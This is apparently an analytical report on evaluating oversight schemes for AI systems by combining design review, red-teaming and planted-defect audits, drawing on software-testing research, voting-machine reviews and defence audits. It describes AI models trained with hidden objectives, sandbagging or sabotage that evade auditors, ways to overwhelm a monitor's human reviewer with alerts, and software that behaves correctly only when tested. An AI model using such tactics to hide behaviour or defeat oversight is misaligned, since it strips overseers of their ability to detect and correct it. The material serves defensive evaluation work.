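A second review leaves 5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 design defects and 5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.05 configuration defects, 4.5 in total. It finds a quarter of the defects the first review missed, although reviewers find 40 per cent of defects on average.

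Now suppose the company instead hires a red team to attack the live system. The team misses a design defect with probability 0.8 and a configuration defect with probability 0.2. That leaves 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2 design defects and 5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9 configuration defects, or 2.1 altogether.

A different team might work on a clean copy of the scheme with its default settings. It can find the problem with the ten-minute rule by flooding the person on duty with alerts, but it will rarely notice that someone has changed a threshold on the real system. Suppose it misses each design defect with probability 0.2 and each configuration defect with probability 0.8. Then 0.3 design defects and 3.6 configuration defects remain, 3.9 in total.

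| What follows the review | Defects left, by multiplying averages | Defects actually left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A second review | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| A red team on the live system | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| A red team on a clean copy | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Each red team misses half of all defects on average, so a certifier who tested them on an unreviewed system would rate them equal. After the design review, one finds 65 per cent of the remaining defects and the other finds 35 per cent.

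Littlewood and colleagues also prove a general result in favour of mixing methods. If a and b are the chances that a review and a red-team exercise miss a given defect, the average of (a − b)² across defects can't be negative, so the average of a × b is at most halfway between the averages of a² and b². One review and one red-team exercise therefore leave, on average, no more defects than the midpoint between two reviews and two exercises. If two reviews would be as good as two exercises, one of each is at least as good as either pair, and better if the methods differ at all.

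If one method is much better than the other, using it twice can still beat using each once. The result also depends on counting each review and each exercise as one unit of effort, so a certifier has to decide how many days of red-teaming equal one review.

The assumption about individual defects can also fail. A red team that has read the review might concentrate on the parts that worried the reviewers, or skip the parts they approved. Skipping those parts would make the team more likely to miss the same defects the reviewers missed, and the sum in the table would be too optimistic. Shared training, or using one AI model for both jobs, could have a similar effect.

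### Checking and testing railway signalling programs

Estimating the covariance requires data on how often each method misses each defect. Littlewood and colleagues had such data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters taught computer science students the principles of signalling, then trained half to check code and half to test it. Each student worked on two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight planted defects of kinds the experimenters had seen at real signalling contractors. The analysis covers 27 checkers and 36 testers.

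The table gives the percentage of defects that would remain undetected. The students worked alone, so the rows for two people were calculated from the model.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| One tester | 47.2 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Two checkers | 23.5 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Two testers | 28.2 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| A checker and a tester | 19.9 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
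| A checker and a tester, by multiplying averages | 19.4 | 21.7 | 20.6 |

In both programs, a checker paired with a tester leaves the fewest defects, even though testers did worse than checkers on average. This is because a tester would find more of what the first checker missed than a second checker would. For the two programs combined, a tester would miss 44 per cent of those remaining defects, and a second checker would miss 57 per cent.

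The covariance was negative in Program 2 and very slightly positive in Program 1. With only eight defects in each program, one unusual defect could change the sign, so the difference between the programs may be due to chance. Still, some defects were much easier to find with one method than the other. Testers missed one defect 94 per cent of the time, while checkers missed it only 15 per cent of the time. Testers missed a different defect 19 per cent of the time, while checkers missed it 78 per cent of the time.

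Four of the sixteen defects involved train routes. Signalling engineers use a rule to turn a permitted route over sections of track into a label the program can read. At the contractors' sites, engineers made mistakes when they wrote these labels and when they checked labels written by colleagues. In the experiment, checkers missed 70 per cent of the route defects and testers missed 29 per cent. For the other twelve defects, checkers missed 33 per cent and testers missed 55 per cent.

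So checkers had trouble with the same task that had confused the people who wrote the code. Design reviewers may have this problem too. If the engineers of the coding scheme never imagined a day with hundreds of alerts, a reviewer with a similar background might not either. A tester who sends hundreds of alerts can see the effect of the mistake without understanding the mistake.

Littlewood and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the two types of defect, treating all defects of one type as equally hard to find. The prediction for a checker followed by a tester was 18.8 per cent, almost the same as the 18.9 per cent from the full data. This shortcut would be very useful if it worked elsewhere, because a company rarely sees the same defect twice but does see the same types again. However, they were surprised by how well it worked, and it may have been luck. The shortcut did badly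 for two checkers, predicting 20.7 per cent instead of 24.4, because it ignores differences between defects of the same type.

The figures for each defect type also make it possible to predict results for a program with a different mix of defects. If half of the defects were route defects, two testers would leave 19.2 per cent of defects undetected, a checker and a tester 19.4 per cent, and two checkers 30.3 per cent. Two testers would be slightly better than the mixed pair, even though the covariance between checker and tester is negative. But a certifier who has already paid for a checker would still do much better to add a tester than a second checker.

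The experiment included only defects that either method could in principle detect. A control protocol also has defects that a reader of the documents can never find, such as the raised threshold, and others that an attacker would rarely come across in a few weeks. The defects that are hard to find by review may therefore differ more from those that are hard to find by red-teaming than they did for checking and testing here. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the difference for control protocols with an experiment like this one.

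### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between two lists can also indicate roughly how many defects neither method found. Biologists use this approach, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

In Finifter and Wagner's data, review found 71 vulnerabilities, including 19 (49 per cent) of the 39 that the tool found. If review found the same share of all the vulnerabilities, there were 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146. The two methods together found 91, so about 55 would remain undiscovered.

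This estimate is close to worthless, as dividing the data shows.

| Versions | Found by review | Found by the tool | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 71 | 39 | 19 | 91 | 146 |
| The Perl version with 18 shared findings | 30 | 21 | 18 | 33 | 35 |
| The other eight | 41 | 18 | 1 | 58 | 738 |

Estimating the Perl version separately from the other eight raises the estimated total from 146 vulnerabilities to 773. The other eight versions account for 738 of these, and that figure depends on a single vulnerability that appears on both lists. If two had appeared on both, the estimate for those eight versions would have been 369.

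The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that no defects are easier than others for both methods to find. In Littlewood's model, if both methods find the same easy defects, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low, but if each finds what the other misses, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

The coding scheme example shows how wrong the estimate can be, because there the true number of defects is ten. The review finds 4 and each red team finds 5. The red team on the clean copy shares an average of 2.9 findings with the review, which gives an estimate of 4 × 5 / 2.9, or 6.9 defects. Together they have found 6.1, so the certifier would conclude that less than one defect remained, when 3.9 do. The red team on the live system shares only 1.1 findings with the review, which raises the estimate to 18.2. The certifier would then expect about ten more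 defects, when only 2.1 remain.

If a red team mostly confirms what the reviewers had already found, this could mean that few defects are left, or equally that the red team and the reviewers have the same blind spots. A certifier who relied on these estimates would therefore be reassured by a red team that missed the same defects as the reviewers, and alarmed by a better one that found new defects.

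### Serious and minor defects

The team that finds more defects can still improve safety less, as the example of red teams A and B showed. Littlewood and colleagues account for this by weighting each defect by how often it causes a failure. The formulas stay the same, but the ranking of the methods can change.

Suppose that each minor defect in the coding scheme lets through one harmful action per million actions, and each serious defect lets through 100. If no two defects let through the same action, five of each cause 505 failures per million actions. The table shows how many failures remain after the company repairs everything the two methods found, first with configuration defects as the serious ones and then with design defects.

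| What follows the review | Defects left | Failures per million, if configuration defects are serious | Failures per million, if design defects are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 452 | 155 |
| A second review | 4.5 | 405 | 49 |
| A red team on the live system | 2.1 | 91 | 121 |
| A red team on a clean copy | 3.9 | 360 | 34 |

If the serious defects are in the configuration, the review finds four of the ten defects but prevents only about a tenth of the failures, because nearly everything it finds is minor. The red team on the live system then prevents most of the remaining failures. If the serious defects are in the design, the red team leaves the fewest defects of the three options but the most failures, more even than a second review.

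Taking severity into account changes the OpenMRS results in a similar way. Elder and colleagues rated 142 of the scanners' 823 vulnerabilities as more severe, compared with 165 of the 185 that people found by improvised attack. The three kinds of attack together added 210 vulnerabilities to the scanners' 823, an increase of about a quarter. Among the more severe vulnerabilities alone, they added 187 to the scanners' 142, more than doubling the total.

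However, severity ratings depend partly on judgement. The scanners had rated the 233 weaknesses involving forged requests as highly severe, but the researchers moved them to the less severe group because each posed little risk. If they had kept the scanners' ratings, the attacks would have added 187 severe vulnerabilities to 375, an increase of about half.

All of these calculations also assume that somebody fixes the defects the methods find. Elder (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, points out that detection alone does not reduce risk, and cites interviews in which practitioners described poor communication between the testers who find vulnerabilities and the developers who could fix them. If the company in the example ignores the red team's report, the scheme still has 6.0 defects, however well the red team complements the reviewers.

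## How can a test campaign itself be tested?

A certifier could judge a red team or a group of reviewers by planting defects in a system and checking how many they find. Programmers judge their tests in much the same way, using a technique called mutation analysis. Nobody knows how many defects a real system contains, so the certifier can only measure the share found for defects that were planted.

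### Mutation analysis on six lines of code

Suppose the coding scheme uses the function below to determine what happens to each action. The function takes the monitor's suspicion score as a whole number, or `None` if the monitor gave no score.

```
def decide(score):
    if score is None:
        return "stop"
    if score < 70:
        return "go ahead"
    return "stop"
```

The programmer has written two tests, and the function passes both. One checks that a score of 20 returns "go ahead", and the other checks that a score of 95 returns "stop". An analyst makes several copies of the function, puts one small change into each, and runs both tests on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the tests detect a mutant if it fails at least one of them.

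| Change | Test with 20 | Test with 95 | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "< 70" becomes "> 70" | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| "< 70" becomes "<= 70" | Passes | Passes | No |
| "< 70" becomes "< 90" | Passes | Passes | No |
| With no score, "stop" becomes "go ahead" | Passes | Passes | No |
| "< 70" becomes "< 69.5" | Passes | Passes | No |

The last change alters nothing, because every whole number below 70 is also below 69.5. No test could detect it, so the analyst sets it aside as an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the share of the other mutants that the tests detect:

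mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 1 / (5 − 1) = 25 per cent

The undetected mutants show which tests are missing. A third test, which checks that a score of exactly 70 returns "stop", detects both the "<= 70" and "< 90" mutants and raises the mutation score to 75 per cent. A fourth test, which supplies no score, detects the remaining mutant, the failing-open defect. The original two tests already ran every line except the one for a missing score, so counting executed lines would not have shown that the threshold was untested.

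No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent, as Gay and Salahirad note in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). Some equivalent mutants therefore stay in the count and make the tests look weaker than they are.

Gay and Salahirad also set out the two assumptions behind the technique. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that people write nearly correct programs, so a few small changes would repair most defects. The "coupling effect" is that tests sensitive enough to detect many small changes will also detect larger and more complicated errors. The ten-minute rule in the coding scheme doesn't fit the first assumption, because a programmer could implement it perfectly and the scheme would still let harmful actions through.

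### Do small planted defects stand in for real ones?

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues tested the coupling effect on five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. From the programs' histories, they collected 357 real defects that had been corrected and that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each defect, they compared sets of the developers' own tests that differed only in whether they included the test that exposed it. If mutants are a fair stand-in for real defects, adding that test should also detect mutants that the other tests miss. With about 230,000 mutants, it did so for 73 per cent of the defects.

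The other 95 defects had no such mutant. Just and colleagues judged that 25 of them needed stronger versions of the usual changes and 7 needed a new kind of change. For the remaining 63, they saw no obvious small change that would produce one. Of those, 37 came from a wrong or oversimplified algorithm that the programmer had to modify or rewrite. Other causes included extra code that had to be deleted and calls to a similar but wrong function.

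Even where the coupling existed, it was often weak. When the test that exposed the real defect ran no new statements, it detected two additional mutants on average, and 40 per cent of such tests detected no additional mutants. A set of tests can therefore gain or lose the ability to find a serious defect while its mutation score barely changes.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically. Sets with higher mutation scores tended to be better at finding real defects, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, defect finding correlated significantly more strongly with mutation score than with the share of statements executed.

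Papadakis and colleagues questioned that correlation in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). A larger set of tests detects more mutants and more real defects because it contains more tests, and the correlation was weak when the researchers controlled for size. Still, the sets with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real defects than random sets of the same size. So mutants are a good guide to where tests need improving, but a mutation score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that the tests find 80 per cent of real defects. The point about size applies to red teams too, since a team with 400 hours will probably find more defects, both planted and real, than a team with 40.

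Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter standard to 144 real defects from the same five programs. They mutated only the lines that programmers had changed to repair each defect, which gave 32,002 mutants. They looked for mutants that made exactly the same tests fail as the real defect, for the same reasons. Only 9.9 per cent of the mutants met this standard, and 74 of the 144 defects (51 per cent) had at least one such mutant. This is compatible with the earlier 73 per cent, because a near-copy of a defect is much harder to produce than a mutant that the same test detects. The 9.9 per cent also depends heavily on the mutation tool, since one of its 31 kinds of change produced more than half of the mutants.

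For a control protocol, the biggest gap in both experiments is that they exclude configuration errors. Just and colleagues discarded corrections that changed only tests, configuration or documentation, and Gay and Salahirad accepted only defects that someone had repaired in the source code. Neither result therefore applies to an error such as a threshold that an administrator raised in a settings file and forgot about.

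### Mutants at Google and Meta

Google has used mutation analysis since 2014, mostly without calculating scores. When a developer submits a change for review, the system shows a few mutants in the changed lines that the existing tests fail to detect. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), which describes the system, explains that most mutants are "unproductive", meaning roughly that they aren't worth writing a test for. The system showed developers about 2 million of almost 17 million mutants.

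Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied how developers responded to mutants, using 14.7 million mutants from 662,584 code changes. The more often a file's developers had seen mutants, the more test code they tended to change (a rank correlation of 0.9). Files for which developers saw only coverage results showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Over time the tests also detected more of the mutants in new changes, so developers were doing more than fixing the gaps they had been shown. However, projects chose whether to take part, and teams that volunteer may already care more about testing.

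Petrović and colleagues also examined high-priority defects that Google had already fixed. They found that mutation analysis would have shown the developer an undetected mutant when the defect entered the code, and that the tests written for the fix detect that mutant.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses mutants to target privacy defects. An AI model is given an earlier privacy defect and writes a similar one into other code. Further steps check whether the change has any effect and write a test that detects it. From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Almost half of those tests ran no new lines, so a search for unexecuted code would have missed them. Meta's engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy,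 so the targeting was fairly imprecise.

The more recent Meta system, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks for defects in newly written code changes that seem likely to cause serious trouble. In one version, an AI model infers what a change was for, lists ways it could go wrong, and turns each into a mutant. The system then writes tests that detect the mutants and runs those tests on the real change. A failed test may indicate a defect, or only that the engineer meant to change the behaviour. The team contacted 41 engineers about failed tests. Eight confirmed a defect, and four of those defects would have caused serious failures in use. Engineers took a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

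These eight cases are few but encouraging. In each, someone wrote a test for an imagined defect, and the test found a real defect that nobody had known about, as the coupling effect predicts.

### Planting defects in an oversight scheme

The certifier of a control protocol wants to measure how well people, as well as automated tests, find defects. A third party outside both the review team and the red team can do this by planting defects in a copy of the protocol. The copy needs the live system's settings instead of the defaults. It should hold no customer data and do no real work, so that the planted defects are harmless.

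In the coding scheme, the third party might leave a log feed disconnected, send alerts to a former employee's address, or give the threshold in the settings file a different value from the one in the specification. The third party records where each defect is, what it does, how to remove it, and whether the reviewers' material contains any sign of it. The reviewers and the red team then do their usual work separately, for their usual hours, without knowing which defects the third party planted or how many.

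A reviewer who reads only documents cannot find a disconnected log feed, so it would be unfair to call reviewers careless for missing planted defects of that kind. The third party should also plant some defects in the design itself, such as an alert rate too high for the person on duty to keep up with, and report the results for each kind of defect separately.

The third party also has to decide what counts as finding a defect. A sensible rule is to count a finding only if someone could repair the defect from the report, which excludes vague reports such as "the logging seems unreliable." Recording the red team's actions also helps, because the third party can then see whether the team never triggered a missed defect or triggered it and didn't notice. Basili and Selby could make this distinction with their testers.

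Some parts of the copy should contain no planted defects, and it helps to add a few harmless oddities. Otherwise a team could do well by reporting everything that looks unusual.

### Fourteen out of twenty

Imagine that the third party planted 20 defects, of which the red team found 14 and the reviewers found 9.

| | Red team found it | Red team missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
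| Reviewers missed it | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The red team found 14 of the 20 planted defects, so its effectiveness on them is 70 per cent. With only 20 defects, that figure depends heavily on luck. A team that finds each defect with probability 0.46 would find 14 or more about one time in forty, and a team with probability 0.88 would find 14 or fewer about as often. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 46 to 88 per cent. If the team had found 70 of 100, the interval would be 60 to 79 per cent.

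Even this calculation assumes that finding one defect doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If five of the defects are in one settings file, a team that opens the file may find all five, so the uncertainty is larger than calculated.

The second row of the table matters most to the certifier. Of the 11 defects that the reviewers missed, the red team found 9, or 82 per cent. This directly estimates what the red team adds after the review, without needing the two methods' miss probabilities or their covariance. But a sample of 11 is even smaller than the sample of 20, and the interval is wide, from 48 to 98 per cent.

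There is also too little evidence to conclude that the red team is better than the reviewers. The red team found nine defects that the reviewers missed, and the reviewers found four that the red team missed. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time.

Planted defects can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. If the red team also found 7 real defects, and it found the same share of real defects as of planted ones, 70 per cent, then there were 7 / 0.7 = 10 real defects and 3 are left. Given the interval for the red team's effectiveness, the total could be anywhere from 8 to 15. This method is capture-recapture with planted defects in place of the first catch, and it works only if planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. If the team finds only 35 per cent of real defects, then there were 20 and 13 remain.

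### Blind audits of AI models with planted flaws

AI researchers already run exercises like this, though they mostly plant the flaw in a model instead of in the scheme around it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and had four teams investigate it. Three of the teams found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the source for this result, describes the exercise briefly and introduces a much larger successor.

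AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questions a model, sometimes with extra tools, then makes ten guesses about what was planted and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. No human team could do this, because people who have learned the answer can't take the test again.

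The researchers used several training methods to plant the same 14 behaviours. The agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on average with the method that produced the easiest models, and in 22.2 per cent with the method that produced the hardest. The training method also affected which tools looked useful. Several tools helped a lot on the easier models, but on the hardest ones the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no extra tool. A certifier who compared two red teams on defects planted one way could therefore pick the wrong team for defects planted another way.

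Other exercises have used far fewer models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. The researchers trained three models to misbehave openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary identified only one of the three flawed models. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it averaged thousands of conversations. Someone who reads only the summary of a red team's report could miss flaws for the same reason. The exercise was also easy, since the researchers had not trained the models to hide anything.

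A team did worse in a harder exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five when it could use more methods. In the first round, it flagged all three harmless models. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate, and the same caution applies to the success at Anthropic. If each model were an independent trial with the same chance of success, five out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48 per cent, and two out of five with anything from 5 to 85 per cent.

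The latest exercise, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), tested auditors on records of research work instead of models. Some records contained planted flaws, 33 in total, and others had none. On average, human auditors fully identified 17 per cent of the flaws, and the three strongest AI auditors identified 26 to 32 per cent. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no human auditor made even a partial identification. The human auditors could run experiments while the AI auditors could only read, so being able to run experiments did not by itself produce a better audit.

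Because Shenoy and colleagues knew every flaw, they could also measure what a second auditor adds. With half marks for partial identification, one human auditor scored 21.9 per cent on average, and the best findings of two auditors scored 33.9 per cent. If the two had missed flaws independently, their combined score would have been about 39 per cent. The second auditor therefore added less than independence would imply, as Littlewood and colleagues' model predicts for two uses of the same method.

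### Are planted defects too easy?

One objection to testing a campaign with planted defects is that they differ from real ones. The person who plants a defect has to think of it first, and may choose one that any careful auditor would also think of. Real defects often survive because nobody thought of them. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their own models, and note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw may make it easier to find than one that arises gradually.

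Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw trained directly into a model may be harder to detect than one that appears by accident. The certifier therefore can't assume that a campaign's score on planted flaws is always higher than its score on real ones would be.

The mix of defect types matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose the miss rates are those from the earlier calculation for the coding scheme, with the red team on the live system. If the third party plants 20 configuration defects, the red team finds about 16 and the reviewers about 2. If all 20 are in the design, the reviewers find about 14 and the red team about 4. Whoever chooses the defects can therefore determine which group finds more, which is a good reason not to let the company or the red team choose them.

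One answer is to plant defects that were once real. Just and colleagues put each of their 357 defects back into the corrected program. A company could restore defects it has repaired in earlier versions of its scheme, or copy the kinds that other companies have disclosed, such as an internet connection in a supposedly offline environment. The railway experimenters also copied real kinds of defect. The third party should leave out any defect that the reviewers or the red team had worked on, because they may remember it.

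This removes much of the artificiality, but not all of it. The company's records contain only defects that somebody found, so they lean towards defects that people can find. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about the defects that nobody has found yet. A bad score is more informative, because if a red team misses most of the defects that other people found in ordinary work, the certifier has good reason to doubt the rest of its report.

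The certifier can also check whether the planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. When a real defect comes to light after certification, the certifier can look up whether the reviewers and the red team had a chance to find it, and whether they did. If they found 70 per cent of planted configuration defects but missed most of the real ones, the planted defects were too easy and the third party needs to choose harder ones. This check requires years of records from many schemes, and a company that certifies a single scheme may never have enough.

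## What has adversarial testing found in systems that were already approved?

Planted defects can be used to measure how well a team searches, but not what a real approval process misses. A few governments have tested this by having people attack systems that officials had already approved, or at least trusted. California's 2007 review of its voting systems is the most useful case, because it had separate teams for reading the documents, reading the source code and attacking the machines.

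### Readers and attackers on the same voting systems

California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked the University of California to examine voting systems from three vendors: Diebold Election Systems, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia Voting Systems. Laboratories had already tested the systems against federal standards, and the state had certified them. According to UCSB, the university's Santa Barbara campus, 43 of the state's 58 counties used them. Each system combined polling-place machines, such as touchscreens and ballot scanners, with central computers that prepared the election and added up the votes.

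Each system had its own documentation team and source-code team. One red team attacked both the Diebold and Hart systems, and another attacked the Sequoia system. The table shows what the three Sequoia teams had available.

| Team | People | Worked from | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3 | Manuals, laboratory reports and two days of practice elections | 31 May to 20 July | No county procedures |
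| Source code | 8 | More than 800,000 lines of code, with the documents | 7 June to 20 July | Little access to the machines, and no means of rebuilding the software |
| Red team | 8 | Working machines, set up by the vendor, and technical documents | 12 June to 10 July | Too little time to test every component thoroughly |

The documentation teams mostly found little evidence to support the earlier approvals. *Review of the Documentation of the Sequoia Voting System* (Burstein, Good and Mulligan, 2007) reports that the laboratories recorded little about how they had tested the system and, with one exception, gave no reasons for concluding that it met a requirement. *Documentation Review of the Hart InterCivic System 6.2.1 Voting System* (Hall and Quilter, 2007) concludes that state officials could not have made an informed certification decision from the documents they had. It also describes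 a "leaky pipeline", in which people at one stage of certification identify a problem that people at the next never deal with.

*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) compared the security policies Diebold had filed with a testing laboratory with those in its customers' manuals. The filed policies were considerably stricter, so counties may have run the system without knowing the conditions under which the laboratory had approved it. Only someone with both sets of documents could find this discrepancy, and an attacker who had a machine and a month to work on it would have no reason to look for it.

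Hoke and Kettyle also checked the settings of the Diebold system that the vendor had supplied for the review. It differed from the certified configuration in many ways, including an uncertified component and largely disabled security settings. They found this by inspecting the machine itself, and a reviewer who read only the documents would have missed it. Similarly, the plans for the supposedly offline AI tests would not have shown a reviewer that the tests had an internet connection.

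The source-code teams found defects in the systems themselves. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, grouped the most serious into four classes: poor checks on data from removable media, encryption that was easy to bypass, weak access controls and ordinary programming errors. Every mechanism for transmitting results or updating software lacked reliable protection against tampering. Attackers could hardly have established that this was true of every mechanism, because a successful attack shows only that one route into the system works.

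Blaze and colleagues did not read all 800,000 lines of the code. They estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, and at that rate the full code would take one person 8,000 hours, or about four working years. They focused on the parts that mattered most for security and moved on once they had strong evidence that a part was vulnerable. They did not look for configuration problems or check that the machines were running the code they had read.

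*Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, describes how the red team got past both the physical and the software protections. The team built and tested seven complete attack scenarios and described an eighth that it had not tried. It easily bypassed the seals that the vendor's own representatives had fitted on the touchscreen machines, a weakness that nobody could have found by reading the code.

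The red team also disproved the vendor's documented claims that the touchscreen machines could reliably detect altered software and that people could change election data only through the official application. Someone reviewing only the documents would have had to take both claims on trust, though reading the code might have exposed either one. Blaze and colleagues also found places where the software did not behave as documented.

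The red team wrote altered software for the touchscreen voting machine. The software counted votes correctly during the official pre-election test and could miscount them afterwards. A county could therefore run its test properly, get the right totals and still have a compromised machine. Functional testing is weak evidence when the system can detect that it is being tested.

### What the second team added

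The California reports don't give enough information to calculate what share of the defects missed by one method were found by the next, as was possible for planted defects. The teams did not match their findings against a common list, and they consulted each other throughout, so a defect that two teams reported may have been found by only one of them.

The overall verdicts are easier to compare, and they agree. The code teams' conclusions are damning for all three systems, as reported in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, slides by David Wagner, the computer scientist who led the document and code reviews. The red teams compromised all three, according to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007). A certifier who had to decide only whether the systems were secure would have reached the same answer from either the code reviews or the red teams, and would have learned little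 more by paying for both.

Each documentation team found at least one laboratory report that did not justify its conclusion, so a certifier who required evidence for every approval could have refused approval without further testing. But that certifier would also have rejected a secure system with a badly written test report. Good documents don't guarantee security either. Hall and Quilter thought Hart's manuals were adequate for running an ordinary election, and ran two mock elections in five hours with little trouble, but the code reviewers found that an attacker could take control of some or all of a county's Hart equipment.

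The red team's most distinctive contribution may have been to show how much known weaknesses mattered. Vigna and colleagues report that consultants at Pacific Design Engineering, who assessed the Sequoia system for Alameda County in 2006, had already noticed fixed encryption keys and the lack of a cryptographic link between the results on each memory cartridge. The consultants rated the vulnerabilities as "relatively low risk" and called the system "inherently secure". They argued in part that the polling-place machines did not run a publicly available operating system, so attackers could not study it and build tools against it.

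The unusual operating system was simpler than a standard one, which made the red team's attack easier to develop. The consultants had found real defects but dismissed them based on an assumption nobody had tested. In the coding scheme's terms, their miss probability for those defects was zero, yet the defects remained. Comparisons that count only what each method finds leave out this kind of error.

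Bowen announced her decision on 3 August 2007. She decertified each reviewed system and then recertified it with conditions, the trade publication Government Technology reported at the time. The conditions allowed each polling place only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, for disabled voters, while most people voted on scannable paper ballots. She also withdrew approval from a fourth vendor's system, used in Los Angeles County, because the vendor had not complied with the review.

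It isn't clear how much each team's report contributed to the decision, but the state kept both kinds of checking. The California Secretary of State's *Election Cybersecurity* page lists source-code review and red-team testing among the requirements for any new voting system. In August 2019, the Secretary of State withdrew approval from the last of the old Diebold systems.

### Weapon systems whose managers thought they were secure

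A larger record comes from the US Department of Defense. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, read reports of security tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapon programmes. Nearly all the systems tested while under development had vulnerabilities that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

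Not all of these systems had received final approval, since such tests help to decide whether a weapon is ready for use. The comparison is between the test results and what the people in charge believed. Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. When GAO asked why, officials cited the security controls they had applied. Some officials at one agency had no test results to cite and offered a list of controls instead.

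GAO describes a system that correctly gave different users different levels of access but did not encrypt its internal messages. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password in those messages and use it. A reviewer with a checklist would have ticked the box for access control. A careful design reviewer might also have asked about the messages, so the example is stronger evidence against checklists than against design review in general.

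Testers seldom needed much skill. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several systems still used the default passwords from their commercial software, which anyone could look up. One system kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not people with physical access.

Some of the most useful findings concerned the people operating the systems. In one test, the intrusion detector detected the attackers, but it showed warnings so often that operators had stopped paying attention. In another, the testers restarted the system and the operators suspected nothing, because it often crashed anyway. Several teams left traces in logs that nobody read. The person on duty in the coding scheme, who gets hundreds of alerts on a busy day, could easily start ignoring them too.

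The department learned little new from other tests. One team took control of a system by exploiting vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had listed. The programme had corrected only 1 of the 20. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it. The earlier calculations assumed that somebody repairs whatever a method finds, which mostly did not happen here. A second red team can check whether repairs were made, but so can anyone with the old list and access to the system.

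Congress told the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019, and in a 2021 follow-up the same auditors found that programmes were doing more security testing during development. But in three of the five programmes whose contracts they examined, the original contract contained no cybersecurity requirements, so a reviewer comparing the weapon with that contract would have had no cybersecurity requirements to check.

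### The dispute over realistic conditions

People whose systems fail a red-team test often reply that a real attacker would have faced more obstacles. Hart InterCivic (2007) objected that the red team had unfettered access in a laboratory, with all the technical documents and source code. The company also argued that the team examined only the technology, while election security also depends on people and procedures.

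The objection about procedures is factually right. The red teams were told to ignore any local safeguards that might stop an attack. Matt Bishop, who led the teams, explained that California's counties had at least 58 different sets of procedures and the teams had no time to examine them (quoted in Media Matters, *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting*, 2007).

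Matt Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, argued that the source-code reviews had answered many of the complaints about realism. He wrote that the red teams had not cheated, because "the built-in security mechanisms they were up against simply don't work properly". Blaze had led the Sequoia code team, so he was defending a project he had worked on, but the reports support him on this point. Vigna and colleagues add that their attacks did not require the source code, because they could extract what they needed from a machine.

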